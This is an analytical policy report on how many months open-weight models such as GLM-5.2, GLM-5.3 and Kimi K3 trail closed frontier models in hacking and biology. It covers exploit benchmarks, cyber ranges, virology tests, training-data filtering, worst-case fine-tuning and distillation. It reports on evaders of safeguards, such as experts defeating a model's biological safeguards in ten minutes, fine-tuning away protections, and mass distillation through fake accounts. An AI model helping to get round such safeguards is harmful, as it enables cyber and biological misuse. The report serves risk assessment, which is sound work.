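The dates explain most of the apparent mismatch between the four-month lag and the 36-point gap. The four months run from Opus 4.6, in February 2026, to GLM-5.2, in June. The 36 points separate GLM-5.2 from Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, when the closed frontier jumped. CAISI's table of scores doesn't include Opus 4.6, but if it would have scored about the same as GLM-5.2, the frontier gained about 36 points in two months. An open-weight model that reached February's level in June would be four months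 behind and would also lack the gains closed models made in April.

Progress at the frontier had also been speeding up before that jump. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was every 4.7 months. If an open-weight model were four months behind, the best closed model would be able to complete tasks 1.4 times as long as the open-weight model could at the first rate, and 1.8 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

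The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's cyber score combines ExploitBench with benchmarks on which GLM-5.2 came closer to the leaders. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of the puzzles, about three-fifths of the leader Mythos Preview's 66 percent. A model can therefore match Opus 4.6 on the combined score without matching it on every benchmark.

ExploitBench also gives credit for unfinished work, with 16 markers of progress for each flaw, from reproducing a crash to gaining full control. GLM-5.2's score corresponds to an average of 3.4 markers per flaw, compared with 9.2 for Mythos Preview. The harm an attacker can do isn't necessarily proportional to the number of markers reached. In the joint UK AISI and CAISI test, for example, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never reached the most serious outcome. For a novice who needs a finished exploit, *q* in the toy model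 could be close to zero at such a score.

GLM-5.3 seems to have closed most of the distance to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench in September, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test of exploiting compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none of them. Four successes are few, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 had passed Opus 4.6, the closed frontier in February.

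*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's tests as evidence that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview have now reached the public without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the result also makes its own lead look smaller. Z.ai's figures support the result. It reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the comparison is rough because the testers used different setups. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint one.

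If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, the lag was between four and five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not make it available to the public, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August with a plan to publish the weights two weeks later. An analyst who counted only public releases would probably start with Fable 5 in June, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored only 41 and 38 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. That would give a lag of two to three months, but the longer figure is the relevant one for displacement.

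A lag of four to five months is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of six to seven, given that the Cyber ECI mostly measures exploit construction. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch is January or February, well before Mythos Preview. But Epoch may have counted back from its publication date in October, which gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, and would agree with Anthropic's result. Alternatively, GLM-5.3 may do worse on the index's other benchmarks than on ExploitBench.

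There is little doubt that open-weight models can write working exploits. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Long attacks without human help

Real intrusions involve many steps, and a model that is good at each kind of step may still fail to carry out a whole intrusion. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model works towards a goal without help. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

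On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI that July, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and which AISI says was not at the cyber frontier. A better closed model must already have existed when Sonnet 4.5 came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier. AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test but fits V4-Pro only on the short tasks.

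Models that look equal on short tasks can perform differently on a long attack, partly because each step adds another chance to fail. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a closed model completes each step 97 percent of the time and an open-weight model 94 percent, and that one failed step ends the attack. The difference would be hard to detect on a test of 70 short tasks. But over 32 steps, the closed model would complete 38 percent of its attacks (0.97³²) and the open-weight model only 14 percent (0.94³²).

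This could explain part of the longer lag and the wider score gap. GLM-5.2 may have been slightly worse than Opus 4.6 all along, but by too little to show on the narrow tasks. If it had matched Opus 4.6 at every step, failures would have accumulated at the same rate for both, and the lag on the range would also have been four months. The other explanation is that long attacks need abilities that short tasks don't test, such as keeping to a plan for many hours or recovering from a mistake.

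AISI can't tell from a model's progress through the range whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the task. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges, though it found broadly consistent results on its other ranges.

Irregular's tests show a similar difference between short and long tasks. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research against real targets. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

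Irregular compared this with a progression it had seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and continuing through models released in 2026. If GLM-5.3 matches GPT-5.2, it was eight months behind at launch. If it is closer to a later model, the lag is shorter. Completing a scenario once also doesn't show that a model can do so reliably, which matters to an attacker who may get only one chance.

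### Is it hacking, or is it length?

The table lists the cyber estimates by type of work. Only the comparison with Mythos Preview measures the lag from a closed model that its developer had withheld.

| Type of work | Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
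| Exploits | Anthropic, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Mixed | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Mixed, mostly exploits | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |
| Tasks of varied length | Lyptus, in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Frontier at an earlier date | 5.7 months |
| Long attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
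| Long attacks | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Long attacks | Irregular, in Help Net Security | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 or later | Up to 8 months |

On short cyberattack tasks, the lag is no longer than the general lag. On long attacks, it is longer than Epoch's general average of four months, but not clearly longer than the eight to ten months on private benchmarks, many of which also contain long or unfamiliar tasks. The extra lag may therefore come from the length of the tasks rather than their subject. An evaluator could test this by giving the same models hacking tasks and ordinary software tasks that take experts equally long.

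A skilled attacker who can hand the model one piece of an intrusion at a time needs only short-task ability, in which open-weight models are about four months behind. A novice needs a model that can run the whole attack, and has to wait longer for an open-weight one. Restricting a closed model could therefore stop being useful against experts several months before it stops being useful against novices.

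Better software around the model could shorten the novice's wait if GLM-5.2 stalled because it lost track of the task. If it stalled because it lacked the knowledge to perform the next step, such software would help much less, and the novice would need a better model.

None of these tests measures the lag on a defended network. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and each contains a route to the goal. An open-weight model that succeeds there by trying many approaches might be caught quickly on a real company's network. A closed model might be caught too, so the missing defences make all the models look more dangerous, but the tests don't show which models real defences would hinder more.

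The estimates are also little help in predicting how long open-weight models will take to match the closed models of summer 2026 on long attacks. GLM-5.3's exploit results suggest that an open-weight model matched one large jump at the frontier in less than half a year. But GLM-5.3 is still well behind Mythos 5 by Z.ai's own figures, and catching up with Mythos Preview at building exploits doesn't mean GLM-5.3 could also match it on a 32-step attack.

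## Is the lag longer for biological and chemical capabilities?

There is much less public evidence on biology and chemistry than on hacking. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month cyber lag can't be applied to these fields, because the study tested only cyber capabilities and AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Testers also keep hazardous biology tasks secret, so outsiders see few results and can check almost none of them. The public results suggest that open-weight models trailed by at least about four months in spring 2026, but they don't show whether the true figure was close to the general lag or much longer.

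### Open and closed models on the same tests

SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on both hacking and biology. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind. This is the most direct evidence available, but it is imprecise. The report gives no separate figure for biology, where the lag could be longer than in hacking. It is also unclear what date the few months are counted from. GPT-5.5 came out about two months before GLM-5.2, so if GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from a few months before GPT-5.5, its lag at release was those few months plus about two.

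SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models know about dangerous biology, examined an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work with viruses, including know-how that people usually learn in the lab. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who took the test. The open-weight models in the comparison were therefore behind the frontier, but this score alone doesn't show how far.

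On another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, open-weight models lagged by at least about four months, and the lag could have been far longer. The test has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, and the only models that did better were three other closed OpenAI models. One of them, GPT-5.2, scored 56.2 percent and had been out since December 2025. Every open-weight model that SecureBio had tested therefore scored below a closed model that was about four months old.

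A small score gap can also mean a long lag if frontier scores rise slowly. When Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 43.8 percent. If that score is comparable with GPT-5.5's, the frontier score rose about 8 points in a year, or 0.7 a month. An open-weight model 4 points below GPT-5.5 would then be about six months behind.

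On broader science tests, the leading models are close together. CAISI tested several of them on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, GPT-5.5 79.0 and Mythos Preview 83.0, each with a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were 1.3 times GLM-5.2's, compared with five times on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. GLM-5.2 is therefore much closer to the frontier in academic science than in that kind of programming. But olympiad problems have definite answers and don't test practical laboratory skills, such as keeping a cell culture alive.

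The UK AI Security Institute has its own chemistry and biology tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. By 2025, the best model's biology score was about 60 percent higher than the specialists', or roughly 61 percent. The institute's charts for these subjects show the best result so far by any model, open-weight or closed, so they don't show how far open-weight models lag.

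They do give dates for fixed levels of ability, and displacement depends on those dates. The table adds a year to each date, which is longer than the three-to-ten-month lag in recent general estimates.

| What a model first did | Frontier | Open-weight models, if they trail by a year |
|---|---|---|
| Beat experts on open-ended biology questions | Early 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
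| Wrote feasible laboratory instructions | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Beat experts at diagnosing problems from images | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |

The last column is a projection that no published test confirms. If it is roughly right, a restriction meant to deny only these four abilities had little left to deny by the summer of 2026, even with a lag of a full year. A restriction on GPT-5.5's other abilities might still have had an effect.

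Risk ratings are too coarse to measure the lag. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, and could not rule out yellow-zone biological and chemical risk for most of them. A frontier model and one that trails it by a year could both fall into a category that wide.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

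Most evaluators test an open-weight model roughly as its developer released it, but a determined misuser can fine-tune it, which means training it further. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could at creating biological threats and at hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web.

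They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. Overall, it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level of danger at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

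The study gives another minimum for the lag. Even after OpenAI used its expertise to retrain an open-weight model from August 2025, the model trailed a closed one that was nearly four months old. The study also tested the capabilities a misuser could gain by retraining the model, which are more relevant to the displacement argument than the score of the model as released.

The study is out of date as a guide to 2026 because DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have all come out since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is eight months newer than o3. If biological capability has even roughly kept pace with general ability, the best open-weight models have passed the level that gpt-oss failed to reach. That matters because by July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating some of its closed models as High in biology as a precaution.

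Few developers of the newer models have shown comparable work. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, but according to Axios, it cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on one of these models would provide better evidence about the biological and chemical lag than any result published so far.

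### Knowing an answer and being willing to give it

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more than the American ones, and in more detail. The test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer counts as much as a detailed right one. Neither this result nor SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks shows how far the model lags in biology.

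Refusals can also distort tests that do measure accuracy. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 64.7 percent, but the other two models scored higher on the questions they answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10 percent, and an open-weight model that knew much less could have beaten it.

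Counting refusals as wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2 percent on World Class Bio, excluding the roughly 16 percent of questions it refused. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 47 percent. A hypothetical open-weight model that answered every question and scored 50 percent would therefore rank below GPT-5.2 if refusals were excluded and above it if they were counted as wrong. The score that excludes refusals is the relevant one for the displacement argument, but it is biased if the questions a model answers are easier than the ones it refuses.

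Refusals are also not always complete. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave a partly correct answer. Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with early versions of the model, which usually offered high-level direction and withheld practical detail. They concluded that this probably limits the help a novice gets, but that an experienced person could still use the model to plan research and spot bottlenecks.

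Novices therefore have the most to gain by switching to an open-weight model, since the closed one withholds the part they can't work out themselves. They would also avoid the safeguards against biological misuse, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. In two tests six months apart, its experts needed ten minutes to get past one closed model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past another's. In the toy model, *d*, the share of misuse that a provider stops, may be higher for biology than elsewhere, so a restriction could lose more of its effect there once open-weight models catch up.

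### Why biology might differ from hacking

Open-weight developers might take longer to catch up in biology because good training data is scarcer. A model that practises hacking can run its exploit and find out within seconds whether it worked, and can repeat this millions of times. A biology experiment may take days, cost money and fail for reasons that nobody writes down, and published papers mostly describe what worked. Developers with large budgets can pay specialists to write problems with correct answers, and most of the richest developers keep their models closed.

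Tacit skill, the practical knowledge that is hard to put into words, could have a similar effect. Internet text contains little of it, so every model starts with the same disadvantage. The lag grows only if closed developers make up for this first, for example by collecting laboratory images and expert feedback. Images seem to be harder for models than text. In the UK institute's tests, models beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments from text in mid-2024, but from images only a year later. An open-weight model that reads text well but images badly would look closer to the frontier on a written test than it is in the laboratory.

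On the other hand, much of what a misuser needs to know is ordinary biology. The same facts apply to growing cells for a vaccine and for a weapon, and a developer that wants a model to be good at medicine will teach it most of them. CAISI's science scores suggest that this general knowledge has spread quickly. If dangerous ability in biology consists mainly of general knowledge and sound reasoning, it should arrive in open-weight models at about the same time as general ability, without anyone intending it.

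The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these possibilities. World Class Bio and the Virology Capabilities Test both require specialist knowledge. A full table of open-weight models' scores on them, with release dates, would show whether the lag is longer on these tests than on FrontierScience, and would cost far less than another laboratory trial.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

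Developers could also lengthen the lag on purpose by removing texts on dangerous biology from the data before training begins. A model can't easily reproduce material it wasn't trained on, and restoring that knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*. They removed material that could help with biological threats from a large body of training text, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either the filtered or the unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous subjects, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

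They then tested whether an attacker could undo the filtering by training the models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance that earlier methods achieved by adjusting a model after its main training.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a large limitation in this protection, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when somebody puts it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. Many people now run models as agents with web access, so filtering protects best against the misuse of information that is hard to find online. A filtered model can still help a misuser who already has the right papers, because it can read them well.

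The experiment also used a model with only 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology that remains after filtering. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses far more than 300 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute calls such results early evidence and says it is still unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. A filter broad enough to stop a capable model from filling the gaps might also remove material that vaccine researchers need.

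Even a perfect filter would lengthen the lag only if every leading open-weight developer used it. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but someone intent on misuse can pick another model. One strong unfiltered release ends the lag for everybody. If only closed developers filtered, the measured lag would shrink, because open-weight models would have a lower level to match.

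### Does a better score mean more help?

All these lags are measured by comparing models on tests, but someone misusing a model has to get results in a laboratory. Some studies using written tasks suggest that models help a great deal. The UK institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

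In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices carry out work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together stood in for the work involved in making a virus. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people.

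So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a large effect, so it doesn't show that models are useless in a laboratory. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have lowered the chance of success somewhat, had no effect or raised it considerably. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps.

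The UK institute reports more positive results from its internal studies, in which novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But keener or more able novices may have asked more questions, and the institute has not published these studies in the same detail as a full trial. Hong and colleagues' result deserves more weight for the models it covers, but those models date from mid-2025, and even the leading open-weight models of 2026 are probably better.

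If the best closed models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, restricting them prevented little, and open-weight models' lag of a few months in test scores, though real, hardly mattered for novices. The lag starts to matter when models become good enough to change results in the lab, and closed models may reach that point well after they beat experts on written tests. An open-weight model that trails by six months on the Virology Capabilities Test might trail by more or less than that in practical help.

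The lag may already matter more for trained biologists than for novices. Trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and do the manual work that defeated most of the novices. None of the laboratory trials described here included them, and none compared a group using a closed model with a group using an open-weight one. Only a trial making that comparison would measure *q* for biology directly, and it would have to begin soon after each new frontier model's release to provide any evidence about the lag.

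## What sets the length of the lag, and do restrictions change it?

Open-weight developers trail the frontier by only a few months, although they have far less money and hardware than the leading companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers each way they might keep up and asks whether it helps the followers more than the leaders, since a method narrows the gap only if it does. If both sides become twice as efficient, for example, a tenfold difference in computing power is still tenfold.

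The toy model treated the lag, *L*, as fixed, but a restriction may change it. The restriction could lengthen the lag by removing something open-weight developers learn from, or shorten it by sending them customers.

### Compute and money

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with less compute is limited to smaller models, and it can also test fewer ideas, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. It may also struggle to serve its models. DeepSeek admitted in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers, according to McGuire (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

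Analysts can estimate spending, but nobody has measured how many months of lag it explains. Ho's "weak guess" is that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the ratio between the two sides' total compute has too. The models don't fit this guess neatly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

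McGuire credits US export controls on advanced chips with helping to create an American lead of about seven months, and he thinks closing the loopholes would extend it to years. Recent models are a poor test of that forecast, because US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, so the seven-month lead arose under controls that were being evaded. Ho also sees reasons to expect a wider compute gap in the next few years, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each while Chinese companies have trouble getting chips.

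### Published methods and moving staff

Knowledge spreads more easily than chips. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release, sometimes with several times less compute. Part of what they learned from o1 was that such a model was possible.

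Open-weight developers also publish their methods. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, describes training the base model on 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning early on, and then using long documents and agent tasks to extend how much text it could handle at once. Both Moonshot and Anthropic can use those details. Researchers also move in both directions, and the richer companies can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about half as much after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho therefore doubts that copying offsets much of a tenfold compute gap.

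Copying also takes time. Even a company that learned every detail of a closed model on its release day would need to train its own, which Ho supposes might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot themselves. A follower can save some of that time if it already has a strong model to build on.

### Further training of an existing model

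Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training produces a *base model* from a very large amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

Z.ai skipped the first stage for GLM-5.3. It says on the model's card, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* adds that the extra training used longer and more varied task environments. Only two months separated the two launches, but Z.ai reports large gains:

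| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for Chrome) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |

These are the developer's own figures, though Anthropic also found a large improvement in building exploits in its September tests. Z.ai doesn't say on the card how much the extra training cost, so it may have been expensive even though the base model was the same.

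Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that closed developers' advantage is shrinking because much of the progress now comes after a model is released. That explains how open-weight developers can move quickly, but not why they would catch up, because closed developers improve their own models in the same way. GLM-5.3 shows that two months of post-training can improve a model a lot, but not that post-training helps open-weight developers more than closed ones.

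### Distillation

Distillation passes Ho's test more easily than the other methods, because only a follower has a stronger model to learn from. The follower sends a closed model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them.

Ho's evidence comes partly from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen2.5 models. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on the MATH benchmark. Ho is suspicious of the saving because it varies so much between tests. Smaller distilled models also perform worse. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model 62.1 percent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 33.8 percent.

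He tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, which makes up for part of a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that wants only one narrow ability can save much more compute. But reasoning skill also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so copying answers can't replace a developer's own training.

As a hypothetical example, if the frontier's effective compute grew tenfold each year, a follower with a tenth as much would be 12 months behind. If distillation tripled the follower's effective compute, the shortfall would shrink to 3.3-fold and the lag to just over six months. A restriction that ended distillation completely would return the lag to 12 months.

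In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, or training on Claude's outputs. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, attributes more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million interactions to DeepSeek alone, but those totals may well cover all three companies. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints, and the White House formally accused mainly Chinese actors of distillation in April, the day before DeepSeek released V4.

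A closed developer can count suspicious accounts and requests on its own service, but it can't see what a rival did with the answers or how much weaker the rival's model would have been without them. The developers making these accusations also compete with the companies they accuse. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America’s Open-Model Paradox* that distillation doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models but makes the last stretch, from a strong base to a near-frontier system, much cheaper. That is also a judgement, and nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

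### Does withholding a model lengthen the lag?

A follower can't distil a model it can't query. So if distillation matters as much as American developers claim, withholding a model should slow followers down as well as deny users access. Filters should do the same for the subjects they block.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 76 percent for the leading American models. It connects this gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to the article, Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit code, and a model trained on it would be as uneven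 as Kimi K3.

As support, The Decoder notes that CAISI and UK AISI had switched off the American models' external filters for the test. But this shows only that the closed models had abilities the public couldn't use, not why Kimi K3 lacked them.

Much of the difference also disappears when Kimi K3 is compared with a closed model of similar general ability. GPT-5.5, which was about level with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, scored 41 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier test. That reduces the gap from 44 points to about 9. Kimi K3 may have scored low mainly because every model below the very top was weak at exploits.

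The timing also fits the Fable accusation poorly. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic had switched it off for most of June. Moonshot could have used its answers late in post-training, but hardly before then. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

Z.ai's models don't fit the theory well. If filters kept open-weight models from gaining hacking skills, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in cyber than overall, but CAISI found that it lagged by four months in cyber and six overall. GLM-5.3 then more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit scores while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations and filtered Fable 5. Z.ai may depend less on Claude, since Anthropic's accusation, as Ho reports it, didn't name the company. But a Hugging Face complaint titled *More refusals than 5.2* hints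 otherwise, because the user says that GLM-5.3 refuses requests in exactly Claude's language. One user's impression is weak evidence, but if the user is right, GLM-5.3 learned from Claude and still became good at exploits.

Mythos Preview provides the only direct evidence so far about a withheld model. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at building exploits four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Open-weight models took about as long to match closed models that were on public sale. Withholding Mythos Preview clearly didn't add a year to the lag, but it may have added a month or two. Nobody can detect a delay that small, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model.

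Any delay of this kind also ends for everyone at once. GLM-5.3's licence lets users fine-tune the model and make derivatives, so a developer that couldn't query Mythos can now use GLM-5.3 to generate exploit-writing examples.

### Why hacking skill is hard to hold back

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as a side effect, saying that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. This is plausible because fixing a bug and building an exploit both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing what goes wrong, running something to check the guess and trying again.

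Programming also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects open models to stay closer to the frontier in coding than in other areas, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Exploits share both advantages. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data showed promise in biology, but it would probably be less effective against exploits, because exploit writers mostly need to know how ordinary software works.

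But coding and exploit skill don't rise in fixed proportion. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are level on coding in Z.ai's table, at 88.2 and 88.3 on Terminal Bench 2.1 and 66.9 and 67.5 on DeepSWE. GLM-5.3 is far ahead on exploits, with 54 percent on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32. Something in Z.ai's training added exploit skill beyond what came with good programming, and Z.ai hasn't publicly explained what. A company that didn't want to say it had trained a model to attack software would also have a reason to call the skill "emergent".

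A developer might be able to improve a model's coding while keeping its exploit skill low, for example by choosing different practice tasks. Kimi K3 is some evidence that this is possible up to a point, but whether it will remain possible is conjecture. A developer that wants to sell the model for security work also has little reason to try.

### Do refused customers shorten the lag?

When a closed developer turns customers away, open-weight developers may gain revenue, learn from more users where their models fail, and have a clearer target. Z.ai tried to attract customers cut off by the US order of June 2026, at first with only a hosted version of GLM-5.2 (The Context, *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, 2026). When it released the weights, it advertised a standard permissive licence with "no regional limits" (SemiAnalysis).

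The available usage figures don't show how many refused customers followed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, five Chinese open-weight models held the top places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent access to hundreds of models. Axios attributes the shift to companies looking for cheaper models. Epoch AI had already noted in April, two months before the order, that Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter, and had warned that the ranking was misleading because most Claude users don't go through the marketplace.

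Download counts have similar problems. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 94,403 downloads for the main model by 2 September and 441,348 for Flash, a smaller version. Some people may have downloaded a model after Claude refused a request, while others wanted something free. Some downloads are probably machines fetching the same file again.

Fable's shutdown could still provide a rough test. If refusals drive people to open-weight models, use of those models should have jumped around 12 June and fallen back after 1 July, when Fable returned. GLM-5.2 is a poor choice for the test because it launched a day after the shutdown, and new models attract attention anyway. An older model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro would be better. Until someone compares usage across those dates, the claim that restrictions create demand for open-weight models is reasonable but unmeasured.

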